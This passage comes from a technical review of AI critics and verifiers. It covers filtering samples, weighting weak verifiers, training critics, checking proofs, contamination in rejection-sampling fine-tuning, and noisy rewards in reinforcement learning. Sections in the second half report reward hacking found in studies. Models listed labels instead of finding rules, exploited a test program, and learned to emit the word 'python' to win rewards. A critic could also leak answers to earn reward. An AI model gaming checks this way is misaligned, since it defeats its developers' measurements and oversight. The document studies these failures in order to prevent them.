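Majority voting alone beat the filter alone on all three sets, even though the critic had seen the correct answers. Across three generators, voting won six of nine comparisons. Voting among the filtered answers did best in all nine, beating voting alone by 0.6 to 9.1 points. A critic that looks for one kind of error is therefore more useful for removing bad votes than for choosing the answer. A critic without the correct answers would probably add less.

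### When the verifier is weak or missing

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, varied the strength of the verifier. They used 28 programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved in 0.2% to 69% of attempts. Their seven verifiers ranged from one that accepted every program to the full set of tests, and included three in between that rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs.

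Filtering became less accurate as the verifier weakened, and so did a form of majority voting for code. This method discards the programs that the verifier rejects, runs the rest on the same inputs and picks the one whose outputs agree most with the others'. Without a verifier, the vote can work only if the correct behaviour is the most common, as it was for 10 of the 28 problems. Where the correct behaviour was second most common, the vote's accuracy fell sharply, and where it was third or lower, the vote failed.

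The team's own method trains the generator instead of selecting among its solutions. One copy of the model writes practice problems related to the target problem, with tests, and another copy learns to solve them. Training does not use the target problem's verifier. The method had the highest average accuracy with every verifier, and its reported gain with no verifier was 35 points.

The gain requires a lot of sampling. The standard run makes 19,200 attempts at practice problems for each target problem, although most of the improvement comes in the first fifth of the run. On the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time, the method gained almost nothing, and filtering ordinary samples with a strong verifier did slightly better.

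The scoring also favours the new method when the verifier is strict. If the verifier rejects all eight submitted programs, ordinary sampling scores zero, while the trained model keeps its score from an earlier point in training. The strongest evidence for the method is the result with no verifier, which this scoring rule can't affect. A developer with a weak critic and a few valuable problems might consider the method, but for large numbers of routine questions a vote takes far less compute.

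### A procedure for choosing the settings

1. **Measure the baselines.** Find the accuracy of a single solution and of a majority vote over 4, 8 and 16. For code, vote on the programs' outputs. For proofs, which have no short answer to vote on, use the single solution as the baseline.
2. **Collect a pilot with several solutions per task.** The pilot for measuring a critic needs only one or two solutions per problem, but this one needs about as many as the finished system will draw. Get several verdicts on each solution, and keep the results separate by task.
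3. **Look for tasks where the critic rejects every correct solution.** If there are many, change the critic or its prompt before adjusting anything else. Decide what the system should do when nothing passes.
4. **Choose the threshold for each number of samples.** With one sample, don't filter unless the system may decline to answer. With two, start with a lenient threshold, and try stricter ones from about four.
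5. **Add verdicts only if they pay for themselves.** Compare how much voting multiplies true and false acceptances on each task. If the comparison is favourable, try three or five verdicts against a single verdict on more solutions at the same total cost.
6. **Compare ways of choosing the final answer.** Try a random accepted solution, a vote among the accepted ones, a weighted vote and the top score. If the top score gets worse as samples are added, use a vote or draw fewer samples.
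7. **Stop adding samples when final accuracy levels off**, even if coverage is still rising. In the geometry study, that happened at about four samples. A stronger generator may then be a better use of the money.
8. **Check the chosen settings on tasks that weren't in the pilot.** Keep the critic only if it beats a majority vote of the same total cost by enough to matter, and repeat the pilot when the generator changes.

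## Making critics more reliable by combining, training and splitting the work

Once a developer has tuned the number of samples and the threshold, further gains have to come from the verifier itself. The developer can combine several weak verifiers, train a better critic, or break each solution into parts that are easier to check.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

A plain average of several verifiers' scores gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which estimates how accurate each verifier is and gives more weight to the verdicts of the more accurate ones. The study used 33 open reward models and language-model judges, whose individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 points.

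A developer with many labelled solutions could learn the weights by ordinary regression. When the team tried such methods with labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Weaver also needs labels for about 1% of the questions, but it learns mostly from how often the verifiers agree:

1. Every verifier scores every solution.
2. Weaver turns each score into "accept" or "reject" and drops the verifiers that seem least reliable.
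3. From the few labelled questions, it estimates p, the overall share of solutions that are correct.
4. It estimates each verifier's true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f from how often that verifier accepts a solution and how often each pair accepts the same one.
5. It uses these rates to calculate the probability that each solution is correct, and submits the most probable one.

The fourth step works because verifiers that can recognise correct solutions agree more often than chance would predict. If verifiers i and j make their mistakes independently, they both accept a solution with probability

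p tᵢ tⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢ fⱼ.

Subtracting the product of their separate acceptance rates leaves their agreement beyond chance, which equals

p(1 − p)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ).

Three verifiers give three such equations, which is enough to find t − f for each of them. Combining t − f with a verifier's overall acceptance rate then gives t and f separately. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs at once.

In this invented example, 40% of solutions are correct. The last two columns show how much each verdict multiplies the odds that a solution is correct.

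| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Effect of "accept" | Effect of "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 25% | × 3.6 | × 0.13 |
| B | 80% | 20% | × 4.0 | × 0.25 |
| C | 70% | 50% | × 1.4 | × 0.60 |

A and B jointly accept 32% of solutions, compared with the 22% expected by chance. C's agreement with each of them is only about three points above chance, which shows that C is weak. A solution is 85% likely to be correct if A and B accept it and C rejects it, but 46% likely if A and C accept it and B rejects it. An unweighted vote would treat the two cases alike.

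The calculation goes wrong when verifiers tend to miss the same errors, as the language-model judges in the previous section did. Weaver then counts their extra agreement as accuracy and gives them too much weight. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an older method that makes the same independence assumption, and it did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings.

### How well the weighted scores pick answers

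Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method submitted a correct answer. The two MMLU sets contain multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model from early 2025.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
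| Llama, majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama with Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini, one answer | 94.4 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Coverage of the 100 Llama answers | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver raised Llama's average to 1.0 point above o3-mini's. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger, Weaver averaged 70.0%, 2.2 points below the table's figure for majority voting with the 70-billion-parameter generator. The paper reports this gap as 1.6 points because its comparison uses a lower majority-vote score on GPQA Diamond.

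These results require up to 3,300 verdicts per question. To reduce the computation, the team trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in verification compute, but its own figures show a drop from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, which is about 97%. The small model is specific to the task it was trained on, so a developer would have to repeat the training for a new task.

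Other teams have found smaller gains. Weaver produced the combined score described in the previous section, which did well on MATH-500 and badly on GPQA in Iyengar's test. Its 43% on GPQA is about what a random pick would achieve, but Lee and colleagues report 66.4% for Weaver, using answers from the same public release. It is unclear why these figures differ so much. Developers therefore can't take a published score on trust, though the 43% doesn't prove that Weaver fails on science questions.

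Weighting may not help on harder questions. Lee and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Gemini 3 Pro to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and scored them with seven verifiers. Weaver picked a correct answer 51.2% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random pick. The best single verifier, GPT-5.2, reached only 53.5%, so the verifiers provided little useful information to combine.

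Weighting is also unnecessary when verifiers are about equally good and err nearly independently. On 123 olympiad questions where this held, a plain average reached 63.8% and Weaver 62.1%. Weaver is most useful when verifiers differ widely in quality and some are good at the task.

Weaver seems steadier than logistic regression when there are few labels. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compared four ways of combining simple programmed checks on 26 layout tasks. Weaver had the best F1 on 18 tasks, while logistic regression was best on 4 and worst on 9.

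Lee and colleagues' method, FUSE, uses no labels. It sets each verifier's score cut-off so that the verdicts fit the independence assumption as closely as possible, then estimates the verifiers' accuracy from how much they agree. FUSE beat methods that used labels in 27 of 40 comparisons and reached 54.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer still needs labels to check whether the combined verifier works well.

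### Why right verdicts aren't enough

The simplest way to train a critic is to collect critiques from a stronger model, keep those with the right verdict, and train a smaller model to imitate them. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 10,000 critiques. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the generator used the critiques to revise its solutions, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

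Tang and colleagues found that the trained critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and that their suggestions were vague or merely restated the problem. This is predictable, because the selection keeps a critique with the right verdict in the training data even if its objection is false. The generator was wrong about 86% of the time, so if the test kept that mix, a critic that rejected everything would have scored higher than 80.6%.

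The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes its own critiques and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward has two parts:

- The critic earns 1 point if its verdict matches the answer key.
- If the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution, the generator revises the solution eight times using the critique. The critic also earns the share of revisions that reach the right answer.

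For example, the tank solution from the first section adds the leak to the pump. A critic that points this out might lead to seven correct revisions out of eight and earn 1.875 points. A critic that rejects the solution because "step 2 should use 240 litres" might lead to only one out of eight and earn 1.125. With a reward for verdicts alone, both would earn 1 point.

The training problems came from a filtered set of about 120,000, each with at most one correct and one wrong solution. Because revisions take a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues trained the critic on verdicts alone for 600 steps, then added the revision reward for another 300. The table shows the generator's percentage accuracy after one round of critique and revision. Both reinforcement-learning rows include the second stage of training.

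| Critic, based on Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdicts only | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, with revision reward | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on verdicts, and the revision reward added one to two points. One reason may be that critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training, which gave the critic more tokens to check each step. The OlympiadBench results are more reliable than the AIME results because each AIME set has only 30 problems.

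A critic could earn the revision reward by solving the problem and including the answer in its suggestions. The team screened the imitation data for such leaks, but the reward doesn't penalise them.

Trained critics can also improve filtering. With 64 samples per problem on the 2025 AIME, majority voting with a DeepSeek-R1 distillation scored 62.0%. Removing solutions the trained critic rejected raised this to 68.1%, a difference of about two problems. On ProcessBench, training raised that model's average balanced F1 from 68.8 to 77.1.

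### The gain in catch rate

Imitation can work better if the critiques are selected for whether they lead to correct answers. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, collected step-by-step critiques, at first from GPT-4 Turbo. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it flagged a step and a revision from that step reached the right answer. People checked 200 of these critiques and found that about 85% correctly identified and explained the first error.

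The team trained Llama-3-70B on this data and compared it with a version trained to give only a verdict on the whole solution. The true acceptance rates below are estimates from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Training data | Catch rate, grade-school problems | True acceptance rate | Catch rate, MATH-500 | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 29% | over 99% | 39% | about 92% |
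| Step-by-step critiques | 58% | about 95% | 74% | about 71% |

Training on critiques roughly doubled the catch rate, but the critic also rejected more correct solutions. The trade-off is still worthwhile because, on a task that the generator solves 40% of the time, the MATH-500 rates imply a precision ceiling of 64%, compared with 50% for the verdict-only critic. This comparison is approximate, since the two critics appear to have judged different sets of solutions.

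Final accuracy rose much less than the catch rate. With 96 samples per problem on MATH-500, majority voting scored 64.6%, and voting after the critic's filtering scored 66.6%. With 512 samples, the critic added 3.0 points. Scattered wrong answers already lose the vote, so removing them doesn't change the result. The critic helps only when it removes enough copies of the most common wrong answer to change the winner.

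#### Training critics for proofs

Proofs have no answer key, so a developer can't easily tell whether a revision has succeeded. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks proofs. Its training includes "meta-verification", a second check on whether the problems the critic reports are real. Without this check, a critic could earn full credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it had invented the error it reported.

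The developers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the generator. As the generator's proofs became harder to check, the developers spent more compute on verification to label the new proofs automatically, then trained the verifier on those labels. This saves human labour, but a flaw that every automatic check misses would enter the training data in a proof labelled correct. The model's strong performance on competition problems doesn't rule this out, so a developer who copies the method should keep a set of expert-labelled proofs to measure what share of flaws the verifier catches.

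### Checking a proof in modules

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, make the critic's job easier by changing what it reads. Their method divides a proof into short modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language. It requires no training:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules and records which ones depend on which. It can then compare the result with the original and repair any differences.
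2. The model checks each module in a separate call. It sees the conclusions of the modules that this one depends on, and assumes they are true.
3. A further call reads all the error reports, decides which are serious enough to count, and gives a verdict.
4. The system repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run rejects it.

For the tank solution, the modules might look like this:

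| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Result of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank holds 240 litres and is a quarter full | It needs another 180 litres | Passes |
| 2 | A pump adds 12 litres a minute and a leak drains 4 | The level rises by 16 litres a minute | Fails |
| 3 | The tank needs 180 litres and the level rises by 16 litres a minute | It takes 11.25 minutes to fill | Passes |

Module 3 passes because its conclusion follows from its premises, so the critic reports the error only where it occurs. A real olympiad solution proved early on that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative, but a later lemma wrongly used this as proof that all the set's nonzero numbers had the same sign. The critic caught the error when it compared the lemma's argument with the earlier result.

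Barkallah and colleagues compared module checking with a critic that reads the whole proof, using the same model for both, and measured precision and recall on individual errors.

- **Hard2Verify.** With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps in the olympiad solutions. Module checking wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution.
- **Research papers.** The team collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. Module checking found more of the errors, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40%. Both also flagged several other passages per paper. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the measured precision is a minimum.
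- **First Proof.** On 16 attempts at research problems, in which referees had identified 24 errors, one run of module checking with GPT-5.5 had a recall of 66% and a precision of 77%. The whole-proof critic had 54% and 76%. The difference in recall amounts to about three errors.

On whole-solution verdicts in Hard2Verify, module checking caught more of the flawed solutions, but its rejections weren't consistently more likely to be right. The First Proof set contains only three correct proofs, too few to show how often the method rejects correct ones.

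Part of the benefit comes from rewriting the proof, since a critic that read the rewritten version in one call also did better than one that read the original. Checking each original step separately did worse than the full method.

Rewriting can also hide errors. If the model fills a gap in the proof while rewriting it, the modules may all be sound even though the original proof isn't. Comparing the modules with the original reduces this risk, but a model that fills a gap without detecting it may also miss the difference in the comparison.

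False alarms are another risk because the method makes so many checks. Suppose a correct proof has 20 modules and each check wrongly fails a module 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, eight runs will produce at least one false alarm for 80% of such proofs. The third step has to dismiss most of these alarms without dismissing real errors.

### What a formal proof leaves to check

A proof checker such as Lean verifies individual steps without false alarms or missed errors, but it can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

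Suppose someone translates the tank problem into Lean but wrongly defines the net rate as 12 + 4 litres a minute, as if the tank had two pumps. Lean will accept a proof that the tank fills in 11.25 minutes, because every inference follows validly from that definition. Module checking has a similar weakness, and for the First Proof test Barkallah and colleagues added a check that each proof addressed the assigned problem.

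In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, readers only have to confirm that the formal definitions and theorem match the manuscript's claim. If one formal statement in 50 were wrong, about ten of 500 Lean-checked manuscripts would have proofs of something other than what they claimed. The manuscripts without Lean proofs still need a critic or a mathematician to check the whole argument.

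Lean can't yet replace critics in most research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues note that its libraries lack much of what modern research needs, and that translating a result into Lean can take experts months or years, even with AI help. A filter that accepted only proofs written in Lean would therefore reject many correct proofs. When a translation exists, a critic can be more useful comparing the Lean version of the theorem with the original than rereading the proof.

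## Using filtered traces as training data

A developer can also use a critic's verdicts to improve the generator. The usual method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a loop of four steps:

1. The generator, or a stronger teacher model, writes one or more traces for each problem.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each trace.
3. The developer trains the generator to reproduce the accepted traces.
4. The new generator writes the traces for the next round.

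*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) describes a single round of filtering a teacher model's traces. QwQ-32B, the teacher, answered 1,800 training questions, a program compared its answers with the answer key, and the 868 traces with correct answers became the training set.

A false acceptance at answer time produces one wrong answer, but in training it gives the model a bad example to imitate. If the training set includes the tank solution that adds the leak rate to the pump rate, the model may learn to make the same mistake in other problems. A false rejection matters less because the developer doesn't need a trace for every problem, but many false rejections can distort the mix of problems in the set.

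### How many kept traces are wrong

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct trace and a share f of the wrong ones, and the generator solves a problem with probability p. The share of kept traces that are wrong, or contamination rate, is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

This is one minus the precision ceiling. The table uses a false acceptance rate of 20%.

| Solve rate | Correct traces kept per 100 samples | Wrong traces kept per 100 samples | Contamination |
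|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| 5% | 5 | 19 | 79% |

### Why more samples can add worse traces

Developers often draw 8 or 16 samples per problem so that hard problems yield at least one accepted trace. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining or Synthesis?* that this fills the training set with false acceptances. They study iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of traces to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one, but their argument applies to any method that keeps accepted traces.

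Sampling more traces doesn't change the contamination rate on a given problem, but it changes which problems enter the training set. If the verifier first accepts a trace on the Nth try, the observed pass rate is 1/N. Setting this equal to p + (1 − p)f, where p is the solve rate and f is the false acceptance rate, gives an estimated solve rate of (1/N − f) / (1 − f), or zero if that is negative. With f at 20%, a problem that first passes on the second try has an estimated solve rate of 38% and a contamination rate of 25%. For one that first passes on the fourth try, the solve rate is 6% and the contamination rate is 75%. By the fifth try, false acceptances alone would explain the pass rate. These estimates are crude because they rest on one success, but Rao and colleagues also prove that expected contamination rises with N when every solve rate is equally likely beforehand.

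In this invented example, the generator solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The developer keeps one accepted trace per problem, picked at random.

| Samples per problem | Easy problems in the set | Hard problems in the set | Hard problems with only wrong traces accepted | Kept traces that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 19% | 35% |
| 4 | 97% | 67% | 48% | 42% |
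| 16 | 100% | 99% | 43% | 48% |

The fourth column dips at 16 samples because by then some hard problems also have a correct trace. On problems with a 1% solve rate, it would keep rising, from 20% to 57% to 83%.

#### How well the experiments fit

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction by having three mathematics PhDs read 300 traces that Qwen3-8B had written and an answer-matching program had accepted. They grouped the traces by how many attempts the problem had needed to yield both an accepted and a rejected trace. The readers judged 28% of the traces wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, which supports this part of the theory. Two language-model judges also found a rise, but they flagged less than half as many traces as the readers did.

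The effect on trained models is less clear. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with different numbers of samples. In the last column, every training set has the same number of pairs.

| Samples per problem | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 21.3% |
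| 8 | 20.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 21.4% |
| 16 | 20.7% | 57.8% | 56.9% | 21.4% |

Only Llama got worse with more samples, and the decline disappeared when the training sets were the same size. Llama trained on three times as many pairs with 16 samples as with 2, so the amount of training may explain the decline better than the quality of the traces. According to the paper's text, 16 samples did worse than 4 in the equal-size test, but its figures show no such drop.

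The team also replaced 20% of the answers in the key with "0". Llama produced a trace matching the false key in 28.1% of cases with 16 samples and 4.3% with two. This supports the claim that more sampling finds more false acceptances. Yet after four rounds, the model trained with 16 samples scored 19.1%, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with two. Accuracy was higher where contamination was higher, so contamination can't be the only factor affecting accuracy.

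Rao and colleagues' alternative, PACE, draws two samples per problem. If both fail, PACE gives the model the correct answer and one failed attempt, and the model writes a corrected solution. PACE reached 22.2% with Llama and roughly matched 16-sample training with the Qwen models, using about a fifth of the compute.

### Why the kept set leans towards easy problems

Even a perfect filter keeps more traces from easy problems, because the generator solves them more often. Critics add to this bias because they reject correct solutions more often on hard problems, as Zhou and colleagues found. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, puts the rates of these mistaken rejections at 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

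Suppose those rates apply to the two kinds of problem above. Before filtering, there are 10 correct traces from easy problems for each correct trace from a hard problem, and after filtering there are about 19. Contamination among the hard problems' traces also rises from 79% to 88%, because the critic discards half of the correct traces and accepts a fifth of the wrong ones.

One safeguard is to drop problems whose pass rate isn't clearly above the critic's false acceptance rate. The hard problems here would pass 21.5% of the time, only slightly above the 20% expected if every trace were wrong. Dropping them removes the worst contamination but makes the training set even easier. A developer who needs hard problems therefore has to find a better verifier or pay people to check the traces.

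Filtering can also change the style of reasoning in the training set. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), keeping only traces with correct answers left 421 of 1,000 and removed many of the long, exploratory ones. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A model trained on all 1,000 traces adjusted the length of its reasoning to the problem's difficulty, while one trained on the 421 mostly didn't. The larger set may also have helped because it had more examples.

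### Filtering on answers or on reasoning

Filtering traces by checking their final answers against a key keeps those that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A critic can catch these traces but will also discard some good ones. Whether using a critic is worthwhile depends on how much training on the flawed traces harms the model.

Traces with wrong answers can be good training data. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on traces from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 50.0% when trained with all the traces, 53.5% with only those that had correct answers, and 50.3% with only those that had wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared 22,222 correct traces with 25,778 incorrect ones and found that training on the incorrect ones kept most of the gain in science, coding and mathematics. In *Shape of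 Thought* (2025), model-written traces with wrong answers were sometimes better training data than correct solutions written by people, which the paper attributes to the traces being closer to the way the student already wrote.

These student models were learning to reason at length, and a trace can demonstrate that even if its final answer is wrong. Four of the five steps in the tank solution usefully show how to break the problem down. A model that already reasons well has less to learn from such examples, so the same errors might do it more harm.

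Right answers don't guarantee good training data either. When a model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such traces with ordinary ones, keeping only traces with correct answers in both sets and training in the same way. Models trained on the traces written with the answer shown reasoned worse, and filtering by answer can't remove these traces because their answers are correct. PACE also shows the model the answer, but it then deletes the final answer from each corrected solution and checks that the model can derive it again from the remaining steps. Without this check, Llama's accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.0%.

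Gupta and Joshi describe a more serious case, in which models had to find a rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels. During training, models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. A stricter checker that caught this shortcut almost eliminated it.

In another study in the review, the model cheated in only 1.2% of the training traces, by exploiting the test program. Two of the six models trained on this data began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Keeping only the traces in which the task was really solved removed the effect.

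Scoring the reasoning can also lower accuracy. When a process reward model supplied the training reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. Using the process reward model only on problems where every attempt had failed avoided the drop. A developer with an answer key should therefore check answers against the key first and use the critic as an extra check.

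### When verifier errors do little harm

Most experiments with controlled verifier errors use reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on a fixed set. Usually, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem and the verifier gives each one a reward. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks while deliberately reversing some of the test results. The table compares their results with four from Gupta and Joshi's review: Lv et al., Xu et al., Egashira et al., and Zhu and Kang.

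| Verifier error | How common | Change in test score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results reversed for a whole group of programs | 20% of groups | Less than 1 point lower | Plesner and colleagues |
| The same | 30% of groups | −2.0 points | Plesner and colleagues |
| Results reversed for single programs | 10% of programs | −3.6 points | Plesner and colleagues |
| Rewards reversed for whole questions | 40% of questions | −3.8 points | Lv and colleagues |
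| Correct answers rejected by an ordinary rule-based checker | Not controlled | −2.6 points | Xu and colleagues |
| Answer key replaced by the model's own wrong answers | 10% of questions | −1.5 points | Zhu and Kang |
| The same | All questions | −9.8 points | Zhu and Kang |
| Any answer containing "python" accepted | Rare at first | −85.0 points | Egashira and colleagues |

Random errors do little harm because they partly cancel out. Reversing every result in a group reverses the direction of the update. If this happens to 20% of groups, 60% of the original signal remains on average, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. Reversing single results does more damage because it changes which solutions in a group look best. If one solution in a group of eight is correct and the verifier makes 10% random errors, it will reward an average of 0.9 correct solutions and 0.7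 wrong ones per group.

More generally, random errors multiply the signal by t − f, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write code. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 20.8% with a perfect verifier. When t − f was 0.3, accuracy fell to 16.0% if most errors were false rejections and to 14.6% if most were false acceptances. False acceptances are therefore somewhat worse, even when the model can't exploit them.

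The "python" error is different because the model can cause it by writing that word. Once a few wrong answers containing the word earn a reward, training makes the word more common, which earns more rewards. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

An error can recur without becoming a trick of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with incomplete unit tests that accepted the same wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The models didn't learn to write more of the wrongly accepted programs.

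Language-model judges can make either kind of error. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted their results. The model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked at 70.4% and then got worse, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, so a high true acceptance rate didn't prevent this decline. Each judge was used in only one training run.

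*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes correcting the training updates for the verifier's known error rates. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The correction failed on answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, and nobody has tested it on errors that a model can exploit.

These results don't establish a safe error rate for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, but a wrong trace in a fixed training set is repeated on every pass. Fine-tuning on accepted traces also gives no signal against the rejected ones. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely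 random rewards, possibly because it had seen the problems before. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions.

### How errors build up over rounds

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each round's training set shapes the traces in the next. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse this loop mathematically, without experiments. Their model collects distinct solutions or discoveries, and they prove that it eventually finds every valid one, and no invalid ones, if four conditions hold:

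- The system never loses a valid solution it has found.
- Every undiscovered valid solution keeps a high enough chance of appearing.
- The verifier accepts each valid solution with at least some fixed probability.
- The verifier never accepts an invalid one.

The proof also assumes a finite number of valid solutions and a starting collection without errors. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so violating one doesn't guarantee failure.

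If the verifier accepts some invalid solutions, the share of wrong additions to the collection tends to rise as the system runs out of easy discoveries. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of valid solutions and 5% of invalid ones, and 40% of samples are invalid in every round. Early on, 30% of samples are valid and new, so 7% of the additions are wrong. Later, most valid samples repeat earlier finds and only 1% of all samples are valid and new, so 69% of the additions are wrong even though the verifier is no worse. To keep that share to 10%, the verifier could accept at most 7.5% of invalid solutions in the early round and 0.25% in the later one.

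Retraining can amplify these errors. If each round doubles the odds of generating a kept solution relative to an undiscovered one, ten rounds multiply them by about 1,000. A wrong solution that is kept early gets the same boost as a correct one. Avestimehr and colleagues show that this effect can be limited by anchoring, which pulls each new generator back towards a fixed starting distribution, for example by mixing in the original training data. In their model, if this pull is as strong as the pull towards the previous generator, the same training at most doubles the odds in total, however many rounds there are. But anchoring doesn't remove wrong solutions from the collection, and it can't help the system find solutions the original generator could never produce.

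The model leaves out how neural networks learn. It treats solutions as separate items, but a neural network can learn a general method, or a general mistake, from one trace. The contamination formula also assumes that verdicts are independent and that few new solutions appear twice in one batch. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, Llama's accuracy with 16 samples per problem fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. This is some sign of the predicted decline, but a drop that small could have other causes.

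A developer can check for the problem directly by having people label a sample of the traces added in each round, grouped by the generator's solve rate. Sampling from the whole collection would hide a recent rise, because the earlier traces, mostly from easier problems, would outnumber the new ones.

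## Overseeing a model that is stronger than its critic

People can label a sample of traces only if they can tell which ones are wrong. When a model works beyond its supervisors' ability, there is no answer key, and the supervisors will miss some of its errors. Scalable oversight tries to solve this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

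Errors that nobody recognises also distort measurements of how well a critic works. Suppose a strong model writes 100 wrong solutions and expert labellers recognise 60 of them as wrong. A critic rejects 54 of those 60, but only 4 of the 40 that the experts missed. The developer would measure a catch rate of 90% (54 of 60), while the true rate is 58% (58 of 100). A larger pilot wouldn't reveal the difference, because the experts would miss the same kinds of errors.

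### Can a weak supervisor still help?

The case for weak critics is that criticising a solution takes less ability than writing one. A critic can fault the tank solution by noticing that a leak takes water out, without working out how long the tank takes to fill. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) argues that a critique can help without identifying the error, for example by suggesting a boundary case for the stronger model to check. People can also benefit from help they can't fully trust. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone.

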